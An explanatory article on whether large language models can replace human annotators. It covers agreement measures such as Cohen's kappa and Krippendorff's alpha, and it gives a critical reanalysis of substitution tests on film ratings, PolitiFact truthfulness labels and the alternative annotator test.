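# When Language Models Can Replace Human Annotators: Preference Judgements and Truthfulness Labels Compared

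## Human labels and what it means to replace a rater

Data annotation means labelling texts, images, recordings or other items according to written instructions. The person who does it is an annotator, or rater, and the instructions, which include definitions and rules for hard cases, are the codebook. A label can be a category (toxic or not toxic), a point on a scale (one to five stars) or a choice between two options. AI developers use labels to train and test their systems, and social scientists use them to turn large collections of text into numbers they can analyse. Until a few years ago, people did most of the annotation that called for judgement. Researchers then began giving it to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model doing a human annotator's job is a model rater. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025)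 reviewed 93 papers on the practice in the social sciences, and 85 of them recommended it, at least under certain conditions.

### Who the raters are and what their labels do

Crowd workers do small tasks on an online platform, usually with little training, and may stop after a few. Trained coders, often students or research assistants, learn a codebook before they start. Specialists have expertise that a codebook can't quickly teach, such as a chemistry degree, years of programming experience or fluency in Korean. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, attribute crowd workers' noisier labels to less training, less expertise and less reason to pay attention.

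Experts don't always agree with each other more than crowd workers do, though. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers scored from 1 to 5. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowd workers reached 0.49 and the experts 0.41. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round of rating.

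AI companies still pay a lot for specialists. Mercor, a start-up that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The contractors write difficult prompts, assess a model's reasoning and grade its outputs, as bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in the Swedish publication Dagens PS, repeats Mercor's own pay figures of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $110 to $250 for doctors. Replacing human raters with a model would therefore save the most money on work that requires the most knowledge.

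Developers use many of these labels to train reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built for this purpose with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Each annotator read a conversation and two candidate answers, rated them on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified the rating in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair.

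The reward model learns from these choices. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score the reward model gives an answer and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities fit the labels. The developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the raters consistently make the same error, the reward model learns it and gives the chatbot higher scores for repeating it.

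Researchers also use labels to evaluate models. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test that Haldar and Hockenmaier use, a rater reads two models' answers to a question and a follow-up, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The majority vote of the human raters is the reference label, which counts as correct when researchers score any other rater. A bad evaluation label can change which model looks best, though it doesn't change how any model behaves.

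### What makes a label correct

When someone rates a film from one to five stars, the right answer depends only on what that person thinks of it. She may misclick or feel differently next week, but another viewer's two stars don't make her four stars wrong.

Which of two answers a person prefers evidently depends on whether they compare the answers directly or score each one separately. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course score single answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same answers in pairs. When they converted each person's scores into preferences, the result matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time. Preference labels can also reflect factual accuracy as well as liking. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims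 by searching the internet, so an answer can lose because it gets a date wrong.

Sentiment, toxicity and political leaning are perceived properties of a text. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five observers read newspaper articles about an election and judged whether the tone made the challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. A label of this kind is correct if careful readers who apply the same codebook would arrive at it. But Nakamura and colleagues point out that two careful coders can read a passage differently without either making a mistake. A stricter codebook reduces such disagreement up to a point, but a purely mechanical rule, such as counting how often a keyword appears, increases agreement by measuring something other than the concept the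 researcher had in mind.

Unlike a preference, a truthfulness label for a claim such as "Unemployment halved under this governor" can be wrong even if every rater agrees on it. The reference label usually comes from a professional fact-checker, and the rater needs evidence that the claim itself doesn't contain. The task is easier when that evidence is supplied. In SummaC, another benchmark in *Rating Roulette*, the rater reads a news article and a summary and decides whether they are consistent. In one item, the article places a white humpback whale off the east coast of Australia, but in the summary scientists report its capture off the Western Isles. The rater only has to read carefully to spot the mismatch. Politicians' claims come without such an article, which is partly why they contrast usefully with film ratings in the substitution experiment in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*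 (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025).

### Measuring agreement

Where no outside fact settles a label, researchers fall back on inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different raters give the same items the same labels. Raw agreement, the share of label pairs that match, is easy to compute but can mislead because raters sometimes match by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe two raters who both use one label 95% of the time and a second label 5% of the time. By chance alone they would match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

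Suppose three raters label the sentiment of five reviews as 1 (negative), 2 (neutral) or 3 (positive):

| Review | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three raters make three pairs per review, so there are 15 pairs in all. Eleven match, for a raw agreement of 73%.

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement of two raters for chance:

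κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater used each label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Raters A and B match on four reviews of five, so P_o is 0.80. A uses the three labels 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, and B uses them 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. That gives P_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, and κ = (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.71. Hayes and Krippendorff object that, because P_e depends on how often each rater uses each label, two raters get a lower kappa for using the labels in the same proportions. In its basic form, kappa also handles only two raters and ignores the order of the labels.

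Krippendorff's alpha avoids these limits by working with disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement within items, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a general method that handles missing labels, but when every rater labels every item, both can be calculated by counting pairs. Four of the 15 pairs within reviews disagree, so D_o = 4/15 = 0.267. The whole pool of 15 labels has 105 possible pairs. The raters used each of the three labels five times, so 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 of those pairs disagree, and D_e = 75/105 = 0.714. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267/0.714 = 0.63.

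That calculation treats every clash as equally bad, which is the nominal version of alpha. But the labels have an order, and confusing negative with neutral is a smaller error than confusing negative with positive. The interval version therefore weights each clash by the squared distance between the labels, 1 for neighbours and 4 for the two ends. All four observed clashes are between neighbours, so D_o stays at 0.267. D_e rises to (50 × 1 + 25 × 4)/105 = 1.43, and alpha becomes 0.81. (Krippendorff's ordinal version, which measures distance by how many labels fall between two ranks, also gives 0.81 here, because the raters used all three labels equally often.)

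If rater C had called review 2 positive instead of neutral, nominal alpha would fall only from 0.63 to 0.62, while interval alpha would fall from 0.81 to 0.57. The choice of distance matters just as much in real data. For the newspaper articles about the election, Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.48 with nominal distance and 0.76 with ordinal distance, using the same labels.

A lopsided distribution lowers alpha even further. If the raters label everything negative, except that C calls reviews 2 and 4 neutral, 11 of the 15 pairs match, as before. But 13 of the labels are now negative and 2 are neutral, so only 26 of the 105 possible pairs differ, and D_e falls to 0.248. Alpha is 1 − 0.267/0.248 = −0.08. The raw agreement is still 73%, but the labels give no evidence that the raters can tell the reviews apart.

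Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on the data, but preference judgements rarely come close. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found alpha among human raters below 0.2 on most of their datasets in which people compared AI outputs. They recommend 0.2 as the minimum for testing a model rater. A paper on software for computing alpha, *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), calls the band just above 0.2 "fair".

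Removing labels that disagree can make published agreement figures look much better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their preference dataset, but they calculated it after keeping only the three closest labels for each item and dropping items where even those three were far apart. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.43 on preferences across the full data, and removing the 13% of items with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.72.

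### Three meanings of "replace"

Model raters are most commonly judged by how often they match the reference label. This suits truthfulness, where a fact-checker's verdict represents whether a claim is true. For sentiment or preference, the reference is typically a majority vote, and Omar and colleagues note that individual people don't always match it either, so nobody knows what score counts as good. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the model or the human label is wrong, and the text may support both readings.

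A second meaning is exchangeability, where the model can take the place of one member of a group without noticeably changing the group's labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) saw reliability as grounds for treating one set of observers as interchangeable with another. He et al. test this by replacing each human in turn with a model and recomputing alpha. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave one person out and check whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to everyone else's.

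Whether a model is exchangeable with human raters can depend on which raters it is compared with. Omar and colleagues ran their test on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool, but three of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters.

It also matters whether a model is allowed to agree with people more than they agree with each other. If a model that always gives the majority label replaces rater C in the table, nominal alpha rises from 0.63 to 0.81. This should suit a developer who wants one good label per review, but a researcher who studies how readers differ would lose part of the data.

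In the strictest sense, replacing a rater means that the swap leaves the final result unchanged, whether that is a statistical conclusion or a trained model. I think this is the sense most users care about.

Baumann and colleagues tested this for statistical conclusions by relabelling the data of 37 social-science tasks with 18 models and checking 2,361 hypotheses against the conclusions that the reference labels support. Even the best models of the time led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that even labels more than 90% accurate can bias the later analysis. The bias depends on where the errors fall. When the labels are the outcome under study, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that the errors must average zero for every combination of the explanatory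 variables for the regression to be unbiased.

A more accurate model can lead a researcher to a worse conclusion than a less accurate one. In an invented example, a researcher compares toxicity in 1,000 posts, 500 from supporters of each of two parties, and 100 posts on each side are actually toxic. One model makes 50 mistakes, all of them harmless posts from the second party that it marks as toxic. Its accuracy is 95%, but the researcher reports toxicity of 20% for the first party and 30% for the second, a false difference that easily passes a standard significance test. Another model makes 100 mistakes, wrongly flagging 25 harmless posts and missing 25 toxic ones on each side. Its accuracy is only 90%, but its errors cancel out, so the researcher correctly finds 20% on both sides.

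A model can also be exchangeable with human raters and still be wrong. If most raters believe a popular myth, a model that repeats the myth is indistinguishable from them, but a fact-checker would mark them all wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model and the humans share.

The concern with reward models is again systematic error. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which several earlier preference datasets used as the rater, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Collecting more labels from GPT-4 would not average out this bias.

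## A substitution test on film ratings and political claims

He and colleagues ran the same test of exchangeability on one task of each kind. GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, first replaced people who had rated films, then people who had judged whether politicians' claims were true. The model passed the test for films but not for claims, and the researchers concluded that substitution is more viable for preferences than for work that requires knowledge. They may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, since average agreement in the group judging claims rose slightly when the model took someone's place.

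### Replacing people one at a time

The test starts with a group of people who have labelled the same items. The researchers compute Krippendorff's alpha for the group, replace the first person's labels with the model's, and compute alpha again. Then they restore the first person's labels and replace the second person's, and so on until the model has replaced everyone once. A group of 19 people produces one all-human alpha and 19 mixed ones. When the model replaces someone who skipped an item, the researchers leave out the model's label for that item too.

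Each alpha depends partly on which items are in the set, so the researchers use a bootstrap to measure that variation. They draw 40 items at random from 100, putting each back before drawing the next, and compute all the alphas on that sample. They do this 300 times for the main results. Each round uses the same 40 items for the all-human group and the mixed groups, which makes the bootstrap paired. They compare the groups using d, the average mixed alpha minus the average human alpha.

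An ordinary significance test would check whether d differs from zero. That's little use here, because with few or noisy data almost nothing differs significantly from zero. He and colleagues use an equivalence test called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, explain the logic: the researcher chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that she would consider negligible, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is greater than +Δ and that it is below −Δ. The test statistics are:

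t_upper = (d − Δ) / SE

t_lower = (d + Δ) / SE

SE is the standard error, s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the pooled standard deviation of the two sets of alphas and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes. A strongly negative t_upper is evidence against a large rise in agreement, and a strongly positive t_lower is evidence against a large fall. The two groups count as equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, so it is enough to check the larger one.

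To set the margin, He and colleagues subtract the alpha of a second group of people who labelled the same items from the first group's alpha, then multiply the difference by a fraction. They suggest 0.5 or 0.8 but don't report which they used. This is sensible enough, because if the alphas of two groups of people differ by 0.05, there's little point in rejecting a model that shifts alpha by 0.02.

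### The films and the claims

Few datasets meet the test's requirements. Researchers must know who gave each label, and two separate groups of annotators must have labelled the same 80 or more items, with at least two labels per item from each group. He et al. listed 11 public datasets, on subjects such as hate speech, media bias and search relevance, and only two qualified.

One dataset was MovieLens 100K, which according to GroupLens' *ml 100k README* contains 100,000 ratings from one to five that 943 users gave to 1,682 films on a website between September 1997 and April 1998. He and colleagues selected 100 films and 38 users, in two groups of 19. In their prompt, they described the model as "an average movie watcher", listed the films and asked for one number for each. This task differs slightly from that of the MovieLens users, who rated films by their own taste, because the prompt invites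 a guess at the typical rating.

The claims come from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation whose editors rate politicians' statements on six levels from "pants on fire" to "true". *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) compiled 12,800 of these statements with their verdicts. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues selected 120 of them for the crowdsourcing experiment in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020), with 20 at each level and the set balanced between the two main parties. In one, from 2014, Rick Scott said Florida ranked first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten, which PolitiFact rated "mostly true".

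He and colleagues mistakenly describe the 120 statements as related to COVID-19. Roitero and colleagues drew them from the years 2007 to 2015, before the pandemic. He and colleagues probably confused this experiment with the same group's crowd study of pandemic claims, *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020). Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), covers the two experiments in separate chapters. The error doesn't affect the calculations of He and colleagues, but it does change what the task appears to demand, because the statements were old claims about subjects like preschool places, and a model trained in the 2020s may well have read about them.

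The original raters were US crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each earned $1.50 for judging 11 statements: six from PolitiFact, three by Australian politicians, and two checks written by the researchers, one obviously true and one obviously false. The workers saw the statement, the speaker's name and the year. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales, and He and colleagues used the labels from the simplest scale, which ran from negative through in-between to positive. They kept 100 statements and 86 workers, in two groups of 43.

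The workers also had a search engine, which Roitero and colleagues built on Bing, and had to justify every judgement with a web address. To stop workers from copying the expert verdicts, Roitero and colleagues removed results from the sites that held them, including PolitiFact's own. They didn't remove every fact-checking site, and FactCheck was among the sources that workers cited most, after Wikipedia and YouTube. It's hard to know how carefully workers read what they found, as the only time requirement was two seconds per statement.

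The model apparently had no such help, since He and colleagues mention no search tool and no documents supplied with the claims. But PolitiFact's verdicts have been on the web for years, and GPT-4o mini's training data may have included some of them. The workers could look things up, though not in the most useful place. The experiment can't separate the effect of their access to evidence from the effect of any verdicts the model had memorized, because the researchers didn't run the model both with and without evidence.

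### Results

He and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. As a control, they also replaced each person with random labels.

| | Films | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Points on the scale | 5 | 3 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
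| Margin, mean and standard deviation over ten runs | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| The model's two p-values | 0.002 and 0.004 | 0.047 and 0.155 |
| Random labels' two p-values | 0.505 and below 0.001 | 0.092 and below 0.001 |

The model passed on the film ratings, where both of its p-values are well below 0.05, but not on the political claims, where the larger p-value is 0.155.

The effects of replacing individual people were similar for both tasks. Replacing one user on the film task changed alpha by between −0.015 and +0.017, with 11 rises and 8 falls, according to the figures in He and colleagues. On the political claims, the changes ranged from −0.023 to +0.025, and alpha rose in 25 of the 43 swaps, fell in 15 and stayed the same in three. (The plots give these changes as percentages, but they match the averages in the table only if read as hundredths of alpha.) Every change on both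 tasks was within the average margin.

He and colleagues nevertheless write that on the claims the model "lowers reliability across raters". They argue that this is because fact-checking takes domain knowledge, careful use of evidence and an awareness of political framing. They add that people bring their own beliefs and moods to the task, while the model gives cautious ratings near the middle of the scale and avoids "True" and "False". In their view, rating films mostly means repeating shared cultural opinions, which the model could learn from the writing about films in its training data. These hypotheses are reasonable, but they are meant to explain a fall in average agreement, and average agreement on the claims didn't fall.

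### Why the claims result is inconclusive

A failed equivalence test isn't evidence of a difference. Tomek and colleagues illustrate this with two small groups whose heart rates don't differ significantly (p = 0.28) but also can't be shown to be equivalent within three beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive. The claims experiment is also inconclusive, since the rise of 0.002 is smaller than the 0.004 by which the averages varied from run to run.

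It also matters which of the two hypotheses the test failed to reject. By the formulas in the paper, the first p-value should be for a rise in agreement, but the results for random labels suggest it is for a fall. Random labels lowered alpha on the films by 0.035, more than the average margin, so the p-value for a fall must be the large one, 0.505, which comes first. (One of the paper's plots subtracts the model's alpha from the human one, which would explain the switch.) If the order is the same for the model, the p-values on the claims are 0.047 for a fall and 0.155 for a rise. The researchers could then just about rule out that the model had lowered agreement by more than the margin, but not that it had raised agreement by more than the margin.

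He and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could blend into a crowd, so a large rise would count against it. Omar and colleagues argue that most uses of labels call for a non-inferiority test, which guards only against a fall. Their simulations comparing tests included a version of He and colleagues' procedure that checks only for a fall. Judged by its average p-value of 0.047, GPT-4o mini would have passed that version on the claims. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, uses an even simpler criterion: a model can substitute for a person if alpha doesn't go down. The change from 0.098 to 0.100 meets that criterion too.

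The random labels also failed on the claims, but they came closer to passing than the model did. Their larger p-value was 0.092, against the model's 0.155.

#### The margin

The 0.155 is probably due to the margin. The human alpha on the claims varied by 0.004 between runs, and each run averages 300 bootstrap rounds, so single rounds must have varied by about 0.004 × √300 = 0.07. With 300 alphas on each side, the standard error is about 0.07 × √(2/300) = 0.006. If the margin had been 0.034 every time, t_upper would have been (0.002 − 0.034)/0.006, or about −5, and the model would have passed with a tiny p-value.

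But the margin varied across the ten runs, with a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.030, so in some runs it was presumably close to zero and nothing could pass. The reported p-values are averages over the ten runs, and eight values near zero with two near 0.8 would average 0.16. The result for the claims may therefore depend on a couple of runs in which the two groups of workers happened to have nearly the same alpha.

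It is strange for the margin to shrink as the two groups of people become more alike. If they match exactly, even another human would fail the test. The gap between the groups is also hard to estimate precisely when agreement is low and each worker has judged only six of the statements. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the bounds beforehand from the smallest effect that would matter. Here that would mean deciding how much lost agreement would change how the labels are used, regardless of how similar the two groups of workers turned out to be.

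#### The number of bootstrap rounds

Another problem with the standard error is that the n in its formula counts bootstrap rounds, which researchers can increase at will. Going from 300 rounds to 30,000 would make the standard error ten times smaller without any new labels. With enough rounds, any average difference inside the margin passes and any outside it fails, however few people and items it is based on. As expected, the p-values for films tended to fall as He and colleagues added rounds. They found no consistent pattern for the claims, which fits with a margin that varies from run to run.

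The formula also ignores the pairing between the groups, because it pools their standard deviations as if they were independent. The all-human group and a mixed group share 42 of their 43 members and use the same items in each round, so their alphas should rise and fall together. A better method would subtract one alpha from the other within each round and measure the spread of the differences. Tomek and colleagues note that TOST at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Applying that check to the differences would use the pairing, and extra rounds would make the interval more precise without shrinking its width towards zero.

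#### One person in 43

The most basic difficulty is that replacing one person in a large group doesn't do much. He and colleagues show that the effect on alpha shrinks in proportion to 1/i, where i is the number of people. It's possible to go a step further and work out what a completely useless replacement would cost. One rater is involved in 2/i of all the pairs of labels. If her replacement uses each label as often as people do, but assigns them at random, then disagreement in those pairs is at chance level and the other pairs stay as they were. On average, that gives:

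α_new = α × (1 − 2/i)

For the claims, replacing a worker with someone who knows nothing would lower alpha from 0.098 to 0.098 × 41/43 = 0.093. This drop of about 0.005 is roughly a seventh of the average margin of 0.034. The actual random labels lowered alpha by 0.008, still less than a quarter of that margin. Almost any replacement would pass with a margin of 0.034, and the random labels failed only because the margin was sometimes far smaller.

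The film results look better, but not by much. A replacement that rated films at random, but in the same proportions as people, would lower alpha from 0.199 to 0.178. That fall of 0.021 is also within the average margin of 0.025. The random labels in the experiment did worse, probably because they were spread over the five ratings differently from people's. So even on the films, a rater that can't tell which films are good might pass if it matched people's tendency to give threes and fours.

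Omar and colleagues deal with dilution by shrinking the margin as the panel grows. The margin is 10% of human disagreement (1 − α) for a panel of three and falls in proportion to the share of labels that the model replaces. Adapted to He and colleagues' groups, it is 0.1 × 3/19 × 0.801 = 0.013 for films and 0.1 × 3/43 × 0.902 = 0.006 for claims. On the averages alone, the model would be inside both margins and the random labels outside both, as they should be in a useful test. Only the raw data would show whether the differences are precise enough for a formal pass.

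He and colleagues also chose the two group sizes in different ways. For films, they plotted the gap between human and mixed alphas against the number of raters and picked 19, the point where the curve stopped falling steeply, so they ran the test at a size where the model's influence had already levelled off. For claims, they used 86 workers, the smallest number that met their data requirements. The claims group was more than twice as large, so each swap had less than half the weight. A difference in results between the two tasks could therefore come from group size as much as from the tasks themselves.

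#### Too little agreement, too few items

Human agreement was low on both tasks, with an alpha of 0.199 for the films and 0.098 for the claims. Roitero and colleagues had found alphas between 0.066 and 0.131 across all their scales and both sets of statements, so the low agreement on the claims wasn't bad luck in the selection of workers. In Omar and colleagues' simulations of their own test, a model that labels at random sometimes passes when human alpha is below 0.1, but never when it is above. The claims fall just below that threshold, and the films are almost exactly at the minimum of 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend. These thresholds come from panels of three, so they don't carry over precisely, but it is still a problem that when people barely agree with each other, there is very little agreement for a model to preserve.

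The minimum of 80 items also looks too low. He and colleagues derive it from a sample-size formula that contains z², but for z they enter the confidence level, 0.95. The z-score for one-sided 95% confidence is 1.645, with which the formula gives 95 items per bootstrap sample instead of 32. Since they want each sample to be 40% of the dataset, the minimum rises from 80 items to nearly 240, about twice as many claims as Roitero and colleagues had collected.

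### What is left of the comparison

The film result is reasonably convincing, though more because of the alphas than the p-values. A useless replacement would have lowered agreement to about 0.178, random labels lowered it to 0.164, and GPT-4o mini left it at 0.199. The model's ratings therefore agreed with other people's about as well as an ordinary user's did. It is a little surprising that they didn't agree much better, because the model was asked to imitate the average viewer, and a good guess at the average should match people's ratings more often than those ratings match each other.

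The result comes from one model, one prompt and 19 people's opinions of 100 films from the 1990s or earlier. GPT-4o mini may also have seen the ratings, since MovieLens is a public dataset. To support the idea that the model learned from writing about films, He and colleagues cite a study by Di Palma and colleagues of whether language models have memorised MovieLens-1M, a related dataset. If memorisation helped, the result would be less likely to hold for new films.

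For the claims, the data can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. A useless replacement is expected to lower the average by 0.005, and the averages vary by 0.004 between runs. The model scored 0.100 and random labels scored 0.090, which is encouraging, but the gap is small and based on only a few hundred labels.

One of the researchers' observations does survive, which is that the model preferred the middle of the scale. He and colleagues report a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.84 for people's labels on the claims, with negative as 0, in-between as 1 and positive as 2. For the model the figures are 1.08 and 0.64. With only three possible labels, the mean and standard deviation are enough to work out the shares:

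| Label | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 30% | 17% |
| In-between | 28% | 58% |
| Positive | 41% | 25% |

The model used the middle label about twice as often as people did, and far more often than PolitiFact's verdicts would justify. The original 120 statements were spread evenly over six levels, and only about a third belong in the middle.

However, this caution doesn't explain why the model passed on one task but not the other. The standard deviation of its film ratings was 0.80, 27% lower than the 1.10 for people, and its labels for the claims were 24% less spread out than people's. Its mean was 0.29 stars above the human mean on the films, but almost exactly matched it on the claims. A pull towards the middle may still do more harm when the labels are about truth, since a fact-checker who calls most things half-true isn't very useful. But that harm would lower accuracy,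 which alpha doesn't measure.

The other explanations are untested. The comparison cannot show whether missing evidence or political framing limited the model's performance, because the tasks also differed in the length of the scale, the size of the groups, the number of items each person labelled and how much people agreed with one another. Testing these explanations would require giving the model evidence and, separately, changing the framing.

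The experiment also replaces only one person in 19 or 43 with a model, while a real project might replace all of them. He and colleagues suggest that a model which matches a gold-standard rater could go on to label data at scale, but crowd labels are useful mainly because individual errors partly cancel out. Roitero and colleagues' workers disagreed badly with one another, yet when the researchers averaged ten judgements per statement and reduced PolitiFact's six levels to two, the averages clearly separated the true half from the false half. A model that matches one of those workers may therefore be less accurate than the average of ten.

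PolitiFact had published a verdict on every statement, so He and colleagues could have checked how often the model was right. They didn't report this comparison, which would have been the most informative about truthfulness, and only measured how well the model's labels fit with the workers' labels.

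## Statistics for justifying a swap and correcting model labels

In a group of 43 workers, replacing one barely changes the group's average agreement. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, avoids this problem by comparing the model with one person at a time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it to give researchers a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace their annotators. Other statisticians correct for the model's errors instead of trying to show that it is as good as a person. They have people label a small random sample, measure the model's errors on it, and use those errors to adjust the result for the full dataset.

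### The alternative annotator test

The researcher needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. She leaves out one annotator, A, and calculates what share of the others agree with the model's label on each item, and what share agree with A's. (For numerical scores, she uses the distance from the others' scores instead.) The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it matches the others at least as well as A does, and A's is the share on which A matches them at least as well as the model does.

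Because a model costs less than a person, Calderon and colleagues let it do slightly worse. The tolerance, ε, is 0.1 if the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.2 if they are experts. The researcher then tries to reject the hypothesis that the model falls short of A by ε or more:

t = (d − ε) / (s/√n)

Here d is A's advantage probability minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t favours the model.

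The researcher repeats this test for every rater, and each extra test gives the model another chance to win by luck. To correct for this multiple testing, she uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. She sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with the threshold (i/m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). She then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as wins. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of raters it beats, is at least 0.5.

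Suppose three people and a model label 100 reviews as negative, neutral or positive, with these results:

| Rater left out | Model closer to the others | Rater closer to the others | Tied | p with ε = 0.1 | p with ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 76 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 76 | 0.022 | 0.0015 |
| C | 9 | 15 | 76 | 0.21 | 0.034 |

For rater A, the advantage probabilities are 0.90 for the model and 0.86 for A, so d is −0.04. The standard deviation is 0.49, so with ε = 0.1, t = −0.14/0.049 = −2.9. The thresholds for three raters are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Only A's p-value is small enough, so the winning rate is 1/3 and the model fails. Without the correction, the model would also have beaten B and passed.

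If the three people are trained annotators instead of crowd workers, ε rises to 0.15, and the model now beats both A and B and passes with the same labels. With ε = 0.2, the value for experts, a model could lose to each of the three people by 17 items to 7 and still get a perfect winning rate. Awkwardly, the test is most lenient where human labels are most valuable. Calderon and colleagues found that almost every model passed on every dataset with ε above 0.3, and almost every model failed with ε below 0.05, so the researcher's choice of ε often decides the outcome. They say that any value can be valid if the researcher justifies it.

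### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The Llama and Mistral models could not process images. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained instructions but no examples. Kappa here is a version for more than two raters, and r is the average correlation between raters.

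| Task | Raters | Human agreement | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating given in a restaurant review | Crowd | r = 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd | κ = 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of articles about climate change | Trained | κ = 0.57 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Trained | r = 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | κ = 0.53 | 2 of 6 |
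| Relation between two associated words | Crowd | κ = 0.26 | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts for a chatbot | Trained | r = 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| Free descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd | Text similarity 0.28 | 1 of 4 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | Experts | κ = 0.49 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | Experts | r = 0.74 | 0 of 6 |

The paper's text says almost all models passed on skin lesions, but its results show that two of four did. Adding four worked examples to the prompt got two models past the threshold on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed.

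MT-Bench is also the clearest preference task of the ten, which doesn't fit well with He and colleagues' conclusion that preferences are the easier case. The models did best on restaurant reviews, but that task only requires recognising someone else's opinion in the text. The MT-Bench result isn't strong evidence either, because only about two experts judged each item, so with one left out, the model was usually compared with a single person. None of the ten tasks requires the rater to look up facts outside the material.

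Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin lesions, every model passed for features that depend on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. In SummEval, the experts gave summaries the top score for consistency with their articles 89% of the time. Mistral passed on consistency because its scores were similarly lopsided, although its scores across SummEval as a whole hardly correlated with the experts' (0.12). A model that always gave the top score would also pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that the rare bad summaries count for more.

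#### When people barely agree

Low agreement among the human raters can distort the test in both directions. If the remaining raters contradict each other, chance largely determines whether the model or the excluded person matches them better, and a decent model may fail for lack of statistical power. A weak model may also pass, because weak raters are easy to beat. On the word-relation task, where people chose among 16 categories and agreed with each other 33% of the time, GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority label on only 38% of items. Being about as good as another crowd worker on this task is a poor reason to trust its labels.

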